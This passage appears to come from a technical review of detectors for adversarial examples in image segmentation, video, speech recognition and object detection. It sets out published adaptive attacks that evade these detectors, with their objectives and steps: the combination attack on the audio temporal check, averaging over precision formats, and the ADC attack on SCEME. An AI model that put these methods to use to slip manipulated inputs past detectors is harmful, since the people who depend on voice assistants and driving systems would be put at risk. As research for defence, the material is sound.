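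F is the set of pixels to relabel, and J is the usual classification loss. The mask M confines the perturbation δ to the background. The first sum pushes the objects' pixels towards the false labels yᵗ, while the second keeps every other pixel at its original prediction. More than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels. On PSANet, a network that draws on distant parts of the image, the attack gave the false label to 82% to 90% of the targeted pixels, depending on the norm.

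Nakka and Salzmann then ran three detectors on four networks. The first was the patch check with 50 pairs. The second, the resynthesis detector from Lis and colleagues, generates a new photograph from the predicted label map and compares it with the input. The third, their own, measures how far the network's internal features are from those typical of each class. The table gives the range of AUCs across the networks.

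| Attack | Patch check | Resynthesis | Inner features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the whole image to falsify the whole map | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Changes one central patch to falsify the whole map | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Changes the background to erase moving objects | 0.57–0.61 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Changes small parts of the background to erase moving objects | 0.50–0.59 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.87–1.00 |

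The patch check did little better than guessing when the attack erased objects, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Nakka and Salzmann believe that when only part of the map is false, most overlaps look much like those of a clean image. The scoring rule may also contribute. Suppose two patches share 10,000 pixels, all labelled "road" in both except for 200 labelled "person" in one. The average leaves out "person" because that label does not appear in both patches, so the score is 0.98, even though the labels differ on whether anybody is there.

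An attack that changes only part of the scene is more dangerous for a driver, because the rest of the street still looks right. It also settles the practical question of whether an attack can evade the check, without a better search for extreme targets. No later work seems to have repeated Xiao and colleagues' adaptive attack with a longer search or a local target, so nobody knows how far such an attack could lower the AUC against whole-map targets.

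### Later detectors for images

The resynthesis detector needs one run of the segmentation network instead of 100. A photograph synthesised from a false label map of a street looks strange, and the detector compares the directions of its edges with those in the original photograph. Lis and colleagues argue that this comparison is hard to attack because it has no usable gradient, but Athalye and colleagues got past this kind of obstacle with smooth approximations. Neither Lis and colleagues nor Nakka and Salzmann report an attack aimed at the detector.

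The inner-features detector had the best results in the table, but it resembles the density detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded with a joint loss. Nakka and Salzmann tested their detector only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Other segmentation detectors use the network's uncertainty. The network gives each pixel a probability for every class, and the entropy of these probabilities is high where several classes have similar probabilities. A detector can summarise the entropy over the image and flag unusual values after running the network once. This should work well against an attack that stops as soon as a pixel's label changes, because at many pixels the new label may be only slightly more probable than the old one. A white-box attacker can continue until the new labels have high probability, or add the entropy to the loss. Uncertainty can also cause false alarms.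 When Lis and colleagues used it to search road scenes for unfamiliar objects, it highlighted many irrelevant regions.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector for single-label classifiers that compares predictions in a similar way. The detector makes ten randomly altered copies of each image, for example by flipping it, blurring it or covering part of it. It then measures how often the predicted label changes, how uncertain the predictions are and how stable the classifier's inner features remain. A second network, trained on examples of five kinds of attack, provides a further signal.

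On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the average AUC was 0.92, ranging from 0.88 for geometric distortions to 0.96 for the fast gradient sign method. The AUC fell to 0.87 for a combination of PGD and distortions that was absent from training. Boughdiri and colleagues describe the attacker as white-box, but although their attacks had full access to the classifier, they did not try to lower the detector's score. The paper lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. An attacker could average over the random alterations, as Xiao and colleagues' attack averaged over patches.

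### Predicting a video frame from earlier ones

A defender can compare a model's output for one video frame with its outputs for neighbouring frames. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) does this with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames. The detector estimates the flow from an earlier frame to the current one and adds a little random noise to that flow. It then moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to produce a pseudo-frame, which should look like the current frame. The model processes both, and the detector flags the current frame if the outputs differ too much.

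The measure of agreement depends on the task. For segmentation, it is mean intersection over union again. For action recognition, which labels what people are doing in a clip, it is a distance between the two sets of class probabilities. For object detection, it is the average overlap between each box in the pseudo-frame and the box in the current frame that overlaps it most.

The measure for boxes ignores class labels, so an attack that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign without moving the box would get a perfect score. It also starts from the boxes in the pseudo-frame, so a false object that appears only in the current frame would not lower the score.

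When the attack perturbed each frame independently, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 across segmentation, pose estimation and object detection, even if the earlier frames were also under attack. Larger perturbations were harder to detect in some tasks. In object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 0.98 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 0.84 at 32/255. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at 32/255 to 0.95. In segmentation, the AUC stayed at 1.00 throughout.

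The adaptive attack tries to make the current frame and the pseudo-frames produce the same false output. It minimises

$$\ell\left(g(X_t + E_t), Y_t^a\right) + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{z=1}^{30}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\left(g(\hat{X}_{i,z}), Y_t^a\right)$$

$$\hat{X}_{i,z} = \text{warp}\left(R(X_{t-i},\, X_t + E_t) + \alpha_z,\; X_{t-i}\right)$$

g is the model, E_t the perturbation of the current frame X_t, and Yᵗᵃ the false output. R estimates the flow from the frame i steps earlier, and α_z is one of 30 random noise samples at each step, so this is expectation over transformation again. Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. They also found that an attack on one flow estimator rarely worked on another, and that the check took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds.

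This attacker is unusually constrained because the search can change only E_t, which affects a pseudo-frame only through the flow estimate. The pseudo-frame's pixels come from the earlier frame. Someone who can alter a whole recording could optimise the perturbations of all frames together, so that the earlier frame still produces the false output after warping. The published test does not include an attacker with that ability.

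An attacker could also target the flow estimate. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) extended adversarial patches, small regions with a specially designed pattern, to flow networks. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, Talker and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that corrupts the flow of a chosen object while a second term in the loss keeps the rest of the flow unchanged. The attack is meant to go unnoticed by anyone who looks at the flow, which is close to what an attacker would need against a flow-based detector.

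### Counting frames that disagree with their neighbours

Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, use a simpler rule without optical flow. They label every frame separately and count the frames whose label differs from both neighbours. If f(n) is the label of frame n and T the number of frames, the share of such exceptions is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n}\left[f(n-1) \neq f(n)\ \text{and}\ f(n+1) \neq f(n)\right]$$

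A video with α below 0.175 passes. A value from 0.175 up to 0.3 indicates a sparse attack, which changes only some frames, and a higher value indicates a dense attack, which changes all of them. In a ten-frame clip labelled "archery" except for single wrong labels at frames 3 and 7, α is 0.2, which indicates a sparse attack. But if frames 3 and 4 share one wrong label and frames 7 and 8 share another, each wrong frame has a neighbour with the same label, and α is 0. α is also 0 if an attack gives every frame the same wrong label.

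Jia and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 0.175, the check flagged 88% of attacked videos and 68% of flagged videos were attacked. They describe the test set as 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, so if the check flagged every video, 67% of flagged videos would be attacked. But their figures cannot all come from that set. At the lowest threshold, they report that the check flagged 95% of attacked videos and 58% of flagged videos were attacked. That would require more than 1,600 flagged videos, and the set has only 1,500. If the set instead had equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the figures at 0.175 would imply a false alarm rate of about 41%. Either way, the check raises far too many false alarms to use alone.

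Jia and colleagues use the consistency check to choose a repair. For sparse attacks, they rebuild the suspicious frames from clean neighbours, and for dense attacks, they compress each frame to remove the perturbation. On a mixture of clean and attacked videos, accuracy rose from 26% without a defence to 48% with the full system. Compressing every video without any detection gave 44%, so the check contributed little. They did not test an attack aimed at the check, and *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that they evaluated the system only in a black-box setting.

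### Perturbations designed across frames

Both video checks work best when the perturbation's effect changes from frame to frame. Some attacks deliberately increase this change because it helps them work on models that the attacker cannot inspect. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) reduces the similarity between the perturbations of neighbouring frames, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) reduces the similarity between the model's features for those frames. Both attacks should therefore be easier for a temporal check to catch.

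An attacker who expects such a check can aim for smoothness. Naeh, Pony and Mannor (2020), in *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks*, shift the colour of each whole frame uniformly, which looks like a slight flicker and leaves no pattern within a frame. They report that leading detectors for attacked images missed it. Pony (2021), in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, explains that the attack was not limited to a few frames because an isolated change looks unnatural to people and to detectors, while changes in lighting are common in ordinary video. A check on single-frame labels would probably miss the flicker too if the classifier still gave each frame its usual label.

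*ReToMe-VA* (2024) instead uses a video-generating model to alter inconspicuous details. It ranked first or second among the compared attacks on all five measures of temporal quality, including smooth motion and flicker. But these measures describe how the video looks, and a smooth video does not guarantee stable outputs from the model under attack.

Attacks on video can also fail because they depend on the order of the frames. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), randomly reordering the frames of an attacked video almost completely removed the attack's effect on two of the action recognition models. Shuffling affected predictions on clean videos much less. The attack was not designed to withstand shuffling, and an adaptive attacker might account for it by averaging over random orders.

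The best evidence that a perturbation can survive processing across frames comes from work on protecting videos. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection Against Image-to-Video* (July 2026) studies changes that a video's owner adds to stop others from training a generative model on it. An ordinary PGD perturbation gave strong protection, but smoothing the video over time removed that protection. A score for how well the generated video matched the person's identity rose from 0.001 to about 0.5. With a perturbation optimised for consistency across frames, the score stayed around 0.10, even under three filters that were not part of its training. The task differs from evading a detector, but the result suggests that an attacker could realistically optimise all frames together, which the AdvIT test did not include.

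*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) calls research into video defences "notably lacking" and still names AdvIT and Jia and colleagues' system as the detectors based on temporal consistency.

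## Agreement between parts of a recording in speech recognition, from 2018

A speech recogniser interprets each sound partly from the sounds around it, much as a segmentation network labels a pixel partly from its surroundings. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) used this dependence to detect attacks. Its detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full recording's transcript. On ordinary speech the two should nearly match. A perturbation that makes the recogniser output an attacker's chosen phrase for the whole recording may fail when the recogniser is given only part of it.

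### Comparing the first half with the whole

The detector measures disagreement with the word error rate or the character error rate. Both are (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one text into the other, and N is the length of the reference text. In this invented example, the detector cuts each recording in half:

| | Clean recording | Same recording, attacked |
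|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the whole | the shop closes at nine tonight | send him all the money now |
| Start of that transcript | the shop closes | send him all |
| First half transcribed alone | the shop close | the ship all |
| Word error rate | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Character error rate | 1/15 = 0.07 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

The clean recording also shows some disagreement, because the cut fell inside a word. In a short recording, one clipped sound can affect a large share of the words.

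Yang and colleagues tested the detector on DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, with recordings of about four seconds from LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and Common Voice (sentences read by volunteers). They used Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the recogniser output a chosen phrase. Using half of each recording and the word error rate, the detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on LibriSpeech and 0.94 on Common Voice. DeepSpeech transcribed one attacked recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half alone as "he goes cancer". A neural network that Yang and colleagues trained to tell clean recordings from attacked ones reached AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.71.

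### What the first adaptive tests found

Yang and colleagues also tried altering the sound before transcription, which is the audio version of feature squeezing. One alteration rounded every value in the sound wave to a multiple of 256. Against the non-adaptive attack on LibriSpeech, this cut the word error rate, measured against what the speaker really said, from 103% to 29%. (The rate can exceed 100% because of insertions.)

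An adaptive attacker got around the rounding by considering only perturbations that were multiples of 256. This attack succeeded on 98% of LibriSpeech recordings and all Common Voice recordings. Adaptive attacks on two other alterations succeeded 90% to 98% of the time. The rounding did make the attack much louder. On LibriSpeech, the perturbation's peak rose from 36 to 11 decibels below the peak of the speech, which is about an 18-fold increase in amplitude. Yang and colleagues give 15 to 45 decibels below as the range that listeners tolerate.

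They then designed three attacks on the temporal check. The first perturbed only the first half of the recording and worked 2% of the time, because the untouched half leaked into the transcript. One result was "this is an adversarial losin ver". The second attacked each half separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer gave the planted phrase. The third, the combination attack, lowered the loss for the whole recording and for its first part together:

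$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\left(\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell\left((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k\right)\right)$$

Here t is the planted phrase, t_k is its opening, (x + δ)_k is the first part of the perturbed recording, and ℓ is the recogniser's training loss. The attacker has to guess what fraction of the recording the detector will use, or cover several at once. The table gives the AUC by word error rate.

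| Fractions in the attack | Detector always uses 1/2 | Detector picks at random from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Yang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the check resists adaptive attacks and that the random version "appears to be robust in all cases". When the attacker knew the fraction, the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52 by character error rate. Each addition to the attacker's list lowered the random version's AUC. The summary of the adaptive tests includes only the last row, where the attacker did worst.

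### The same attack, done properly

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined this detector along with twelve defences for images. They noticed that the original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. This suggested that the attack's search was faulty, as it had been for the image detector that Athalye and colleagues broke.

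They used nearly the same objective as the combination attack:

$$L(x') = L\left(f(x'),\, t\right) + L\left(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}\right)$$

f is the recogniser, x′ the attacked recording and x′_pre its first part. The opening t_pre always comes from the planted phrase, and is as long as whatever the first part currently produces. If the first half of the invented recording currently gives the eight characters "the ship", the attack pushes it towards "send him". Taking the opening from the current transcript of the whole recording would make the two terms pull against each other, because that transcript is still wrong during the search. Once the phrase came out and the first part matched exactly, the attack tightened its limit on the perturbation and searched again.

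The attack covered the fractions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at once, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it also worked for the fractions in between. It made the recogniser output the attacker's phrase and evaded the detector every time. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, so the size of the perturbation is more informative. The median largest change to any value in the sound wave was 46, on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser. Evading the detector therefore made the perturbation about one decibel louder.

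Tramèr and colleagues could not establish exactly what had gone wrong in the original tests, because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code. They first suspected the use of a single weight c on both loss terms, but their own attack worked without a second weight. They also suspected the procedure that keeps shrinking the perturbation, which is easy to get wrong. They proposed a stricter check, which transcribes both halves of the recording separately and compares the joined transcripts with the transcript of the whole, but left it as an exercise for the reader.

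Two other groups evaded the check by changing the shape of the perturbation. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020), limited the change at each moment to 20% of the original signal's strength there, so pauses stayed almost silent. When the check used half of each recording, its AUC was 0.52, against 0.93 for the earlier attack. The choice of recogniser may explain part of the drop, because the new attack targeted Wav2letter+, while the 0.93 is Yang and colleagues' figure for DeepSpeech. Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (2020), explicitly controlled the temporal dependency of the attacked recording and also report much lower detectability.

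### Attackers who only want a wrong transcript

All of these attackers wanted a particular phrase in the transcript. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) considers a dissident whose government transcribes phone calls and searches the text for keywords. Any wrong transcript will do for the dissident, as long as the other person on the line can still understand what is said.

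The attack splits the speech into its component frequencies, discards the faintest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It requires no knowledge of the recogniser and at most 15 queries to it. Recognisers depend on the faint components, which people barely notice are missing. In a listening test over the phone, 61 people transcribed the altered passages almost as accurately as the unaltered ones.

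Abdullah and colleagues ran the temporal check on 266 attacked and 534 clean recordings, using Google's recogniser and the first half of each recording. The AUC was 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the attack was not designed to evade the check. This is probably because discarding faint frequencies garbles each stretch of speech in much the same way on its own as within the full recording, so the recogniser produces the same wrong words for the first half either way.

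An attacker who wants to plant a command has to control every word, and the first half of the recording has to produce the matching part of that command. The dissident can use any of a vast number of wrong transcripts, including an empty one, which agrees perfectly with the empty transcript of the recording's first half. A fifth of the attacked recordings produced no text, and Abdullah and colleagues left these out of the AUC, which probably made the detector look slightly better than it was. An operator could flag blank transcripts separately, but would then also get an alarm for every silent or very noisy recording.

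### Agreement between several recognisers

A recording that one recogniser consistently transcribes as nonsense may produce different nonsense on another. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes MVP-EARS, a system that borrows an idea from flight-control software, where independent teams write several versions of a program so that one flaw rarely affects them all. MVP-EARS sends each recording to the recogniser it protects and to up to three others. It then converts the transcripts to a phonetic code, so that words that sound alike count as similar, and scores how closely each of the other transcripts matches the protected recogniser's. A small classifier uses these scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial.

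In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and the attack made DeepSpeech output "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers both returned the true words. Even the next version of DeepSpeech, which has the same architecture, output "I wish you live".

In a test on 2,400 clean and 2,400 attacked recordings, the system with three additional recognisers classified 99.88% correctly, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. The clean recordings came from audiobooks in the easier part of LibriSpeech. False alarms would presumably be more common with accents or background noise, where recognisers disagree more. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, a less accurate recogniser, for the comparison, the system classified fewer than 80% of recordings correctly.

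The system also flagged more than 90% of recordings in which loud noise had garbled the transcript, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. This suggests the system might catch the dissident's attack better than the temporal check does, although plain noise is a cruder way to garble speech.

None of the attacks tried to fool more than one recogniser. Zeng and colleagues could not produce such an attack, so they simulated it by giving the classifier invented scores. To simulate an attack that fooled the protected recogniser and one other, for example, they took the score for that pair from clean recordings and the remaining scores from attacked ones. A classifier trained only on the real attacks caught between 30% and 65% of simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers. After training on these simulated attacks, it was right 97% of the time.

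This test assumes that at least one recogniser stays correct. If all four give the planted phrase, training on the scores cannot help. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the system will also probably miss a planted command that sounds much like the original words.

The strength of *MVP-EARS* therefore depends on how hard it is to fool several recognisers at once. An attacker with access to all of them can attack them together by adding up their losses, but Google and Amazon keep the internals of theirs secret. Zeng and colleagues recommend running several recognisers locally to avoid delays, for example two versions of DeepSpeech. Both versions are public, so a white-box attacker could target them together. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, still lists two methods for checking the output of speech recognisers, *MVP-EARS* and the temporal check.

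### One recogniser at three precisions

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, get several transcripts from a single recogniser by changing how precisely the computer stores numbers. They use the standard 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round more coarsely. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript in all three. A perturbation tuned in one format often loses some of its effect in another. The detector averages the word error rate over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of transcripts, where K is the number of formats:

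$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{WER}\left(f_{p_i}(x),\, f_{p_j}(x)\right)$$

If two transcripts agree and the third differs from each of them in 30% of its words, D is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. The detector flags an input whose score is unusual for clean speech.

Against non-adaptive attacks on LibriSpeech, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 for two older kinds of recogniser, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for a Transformer model and OpenAI's Whisper. In the same test, the temporal check scored 0.81 to 0.96, with its best result on Whisper, so it still works on modern recognisers when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. But it failed on recordings of one or two words, which Pizarro and colleagues had to exclude. This is a serious weakness for voice assistants, because many commands are that short.

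Choosing the format at random also disrupted attacks when no detector was used. Between 12% and 66% of attacked recordings no longer produced the exact planted phrase, though most of its words usually remained.

The adaptive attack averages the loss over the three formats, similar to how Tramèr and colleagues had broken an image defence based on mixed precision. This attack also always got its target phrase transcribed, and the detector's AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48.

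Pizarro and colleagues then combined their check with DistriBlock, an earlier detector that uses the recogniser's uncertainty about each piece of text. One combination adds the average uncertainty to the disagreement score. The other doesn't use the transcripts and compares the average uncertainty in each of the three formats. The next table shows the results of adaptive attacks on three versions of a recogniser for German. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times as much energy as the perturbation, and at 0 decibels they have equal energy.

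| Detector under adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Precision check alone | 17.4 to 18.8 | 0.47–0.48 |
| DistriBlock alone | 14.5 to 15.3 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Disagreement plus uncertainty | 8.4 to 10.1 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Uncertainty in all three formats | −0.5 to 3.6 | 0.47–0.53 |

Non-adaptive attacks on the same recognisers had ratios of 19 to 20 decibels, so evading the precision check alone lowered the ratio by 1 to 2.5 decibels. Evading the last combination lowered it by about 16 to 20 decibels, and in one case the perturbation had more energy than the speech.

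### Is a louder attack a lasting gain?

A defence that forces the attacker to add louder noise has some value even if the attacker can always evade the detector. But tests show only how much extra noise the best attack so far has needed, and a better search can reduce that amount. The temporal check seemed hard to evade in 2018, but two years later an attack evaded it with one decibel of extra noise. Pizarro and colleagues gave each adaptive attack 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for their non-adaptive ones, so a longer search may remove some of the 16 to 20 decibels of extra noise.

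Decibels are also a poor measure of what people hear. Zhang and colleagues played 20 volunteers pairs of recordings with the same peak noise level. In each pair, one recording had noise that rose and fell with the speech, and the volunteers judged that recording closer to the original at least 96% of the time. Pizarro and colleagues used attacks that hide noise below the threshold of hearing, but only in their non-adaptive tests. They expect people to notice the adaptive attacks easily, which is very likely at 0 decibels, but they report no listening test.

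Against the loudest attacks, the detector's AUC was close to 0.5, so it no longer gave a useful warning. A person in the room might notice the hiss before a voice assistant acts on the recording, but this requires someone to be there and listening. An operator could reject noisy recordings automatically, but this would also reject some harmless ones made in cars and kitchens.

The gain is therefore real for systems with a human listener, but it is provisional until stronger attacks have failed to lower the noise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the wider field as a "persistent cycle" of defences and adaptive attacks that break them. The speech detectors fit this pattern, but the combined defence is harder to evade than the temporal check was. Its designers' own adaptive attack succeeded only by adding noise about as loud as the speaker.

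## Object context in scenes, from 2020

A defender can compare two overlapping patches, or a recording and its first half, without knowing anything about the world, because the model should give matching answers. Different objects in a photograph have different labels, so to check them against each other the defender must first learn which objects belong together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to learn this from ordinary photographs and used it to check an object detector. They called the check SCEME, and Yin and colleagues later evaded it with their ADC attack.

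### How SCEME scores a region

SCEME is an addition to Faster R-CNN, an object detector that works in two stages. The first stage proposes rectangular regions that may contain something, often several for one object. The second stage labels each region as an object or as background. SCEME treats every region as a node in a graph, adds a node for the whole scene and connects them all. Each node starts with the features that Faster R-CNN computed for its region and then receives information from the other nodes. The graph covers four kinds of context:

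- **Same object:** regions that cover the same object should get the same label.
- **Other objects:** some objects tend to appear together, at typical distances and relative sizes.
- **Background:** some objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds.
- **Whole scene:** an object should suit the scene as a whole.

A component called a gated recurrent unit merges the incoming information with the region's own features. It has two gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The reset gate controls which of the region's own features matter for reading the message, and the update gate controls how much of each feature survives. With an update gate of 0.9, a feature keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new one. SCEME uses one such unit for messages from other regions and one for messages from the whole scene, which makes four gates. The gates and the region's own features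 r together form its context profile:

$$x = \left[\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,\right]$$

The last step uses auto-encoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An auto-encoder trained only on aeroplane profiles rebuilds those well and most others badly. Li and colleagues trained one for each class, including background. The check runs each region's profile through the auto-encoder for the *predicted* class and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. If an attack causes a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, the speed-limit auto-encoder receives the profile of an object at a pedestrian crossing, which it should rebuild poorly.

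### How much of the detection comes from context?

The table shows AUCs for non-adaptive attacks that aim to give an object the wrong category, hide an object, or make one appear where there is none. The sticker attacks change only the object's surface, using smooth, printable patterns, although Li and colleagues added these to the photographs digitally. "Own features" is a version of the check without the four gates.

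| Attack | Pascal VOC: own features | Pascal VOC: full profile | MS COCO: own features | MS COCO: full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category, digital | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hiding, digital | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Appearing, digital | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Wrong category, stickers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Hiding, stickers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Appearing, stickers | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

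The full profile scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. Feature squeezing, which Li and colleagues adapted to work on regions, scored between 0.54 and 0.78. The COCO results cover only 11 of the 80 object categories because the others had too few examples to train an auto-encoder.

Most of this performance came from the region's own features, and the gates never added more than 0.08. Those features already contain some context, since the deeper layers of Faster R-CNN draw on a wide area of the image. Even so, SCEME has a lot in common with the density detector that Carlini and Wagner broke, which also measured whether inner features were typical of the predicted label.

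Results for photographs with a single object support the same conclusion. Such photographs have no relations between objects to check, yet the AUC for digital wrong-category attacks on COCO was 0.98 with one object, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with six. Li and colleagues suggest that objects get smaller as their number grows, so each has fewer overlapping regions to compare, and that relations between objects make up for this only in crowded scenes. The AUC did rise with the number of regions, from 0.90 for objects with one to three regions to 0.99 for those with nine to twelve.

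Context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 stop signs from COCO and set the threshold so that the check flagged 0.1% of clean regions. The full profile caught 54% of the attacked signs, while the version using only the region's own features caught 33%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the full profile caught 93% and the other version 91%.

These false alarm rates are per region, but an operator handles whole images. Faster R-CNN can propose hundreds of regions per image. With 300 regions and independent errors, a rate of 0.1% per region would cause at least one false alarm in 26% of clean images (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Errors within an image are probably not independent, so the real share should be lower, though still far above 0.1%.

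### Describing a scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internal layers of Faster R-CNN, so it does not work with other designs of object detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that needs only the detector's final list of objects. It divides the photograph into a three-by-three grid and turns each object into a "word" made of its category and its cell. The 20 categories of Pascal VOC give a vocabulary of 180 words, and the 80 categories of COCO give 720. The words, in order of their cells, form a sentence that describes the scene.

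Yin and colleagues trained a language model of the BERT type on such sentences from correctly labelled photographs. During training, the model has to guess words that the researchers have covered up. The finished check, SCENE-BERT, covers each word tᵢ of a new sentence T in turn and records the model's confidence f in the word that was really there. The lowest confidence is the score for the whole image:

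$$c = \min_i\ f\left(t_i \mid T \text{ without } t_i\right)$$

For example, suppose a street scene contains a person, a bicycle and a car, and the model gives these words confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 when it guesses each from the other two. The score is the lowest of these, 0.2. If an attack changes the bicycle's label to "dining table", the confidences might fall to 0.1 for the person, 0.01 for the table and 0.05 for the car, and the score to 0.01.

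On Pascal VOC with Faster R-CNN, SCENE-BERT had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting attacks that changed an object's category, 0.74 for those that hid an object and 0.88 for those that made one appear. SCEME reached 0.93, 0.95 and 0.87 when each image was scored by its highest region error. SCENE-BERT did about as well with YOLO, a one-stage object detector that SCEME cannot protect. SCENE-BERT also detected a few attacks that SCEME missed, including one that turned a horse into a dining table. Yin and colleagues left out photographs with only one object, since a one-word sentence has no context, and they tested only non-adaptive attacks.

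For hiding attacks on COCO, the context-based defence had an AUC of only 0.55. COCO photographs contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in Pascal VOC, and a crowded scene remains plausible when one object disappears. Feature squeezing, which does not use scene context, had higher AUCs on the same attacks: 0.74 for Faster R-CNN and 0.60 for YOLO.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SCENE-BERT also misses changes that suit the scene, such as turning a bus into a car. They argue that these changes do less harm, because a self-driving car is unlikely to hit a bus it mistakes for a car. That is reasonable when the two objects are similar, but an attack that hides a pedestrian can be deadly.

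### ADC's joint objective and its three steps

Several of the researchers behind SCEME then set out to break it. Yin and colleagues started from a joint loss like the one that had defeated earlier detectors. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad L_{\text{cls}}\left(P, C^*\right) + \alpha \sum_i L_{\text{recon}}\left(f_i,\ A_{c_i}(f_i)\right) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 10$$

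P contains the object detector's class probabilities, and C* contains the labels the attacker wants, namely the false label for the chosen object and the true labels for everything else. Region i has context profile fᵢ and predicted class cᵢ, and A is the auto-encoder for that class. The second term is the total reconstruction error, weighted by α. The limit of 10 is on the 0-to-255 scale.

Yin and colleagues could not minimise this loss directly. The predicted class determines which auto-encoder applies, so the second term changes abruptly whenever a label changes during the search. The auto-encoders were also separate from the object detector, which meant that no gradient ran from the reconstruction error back to the pixels. They approximated the solution in three steps:

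1. Change the image with an ordinary targeted attack until the object detector outputs the labels C*.
2. Leave the image alone and adjust its context profiles directly, by at most 0.1 per feature, so that the auto-encoders rebuild them better. The results are the target profiles F*.
3. Change the image again so that the object detector produces both the labels C* and the profiles F*.

Step 3 needs gradients only from the object detector, because F* is a fixed target. The attack ran ten rounds of step 1 and one round of each other step, so very little of the attack went into evading the check. A white-box attacker could probably also remove the obstacles by connecting the networks in code and always using the target class's auto-encoder. ADC's results are therefore more likely to understate SCEME's weakness than to overstate it.

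### Results with full knowledge of the check

The threshold in these tests flagged 10% of clean images. Each entry shows fooling rate × bypass rate = undetected success rate.

| Goal | Attack that ignores the check | ADC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category, VOC | 97.0% × 19.9% = 19% | 88.6% × 90.5% = 80% |
| Hiding, VOC | 98.6% × 30.1% = 30% | 98.6% × 87.2% = 86% |
| Appearing, VOC | 90.5% × 43.6% = 39% | 68.2% × 96.4% = 66% |
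| Wrong category, COCO | 93.1% × 11.9% = 11% | 86.9% × 83.7% = 73% |
| Hiding, COCO | 97.3% × 11.2% = 11% | 90.8% × 75.5% = 69% |
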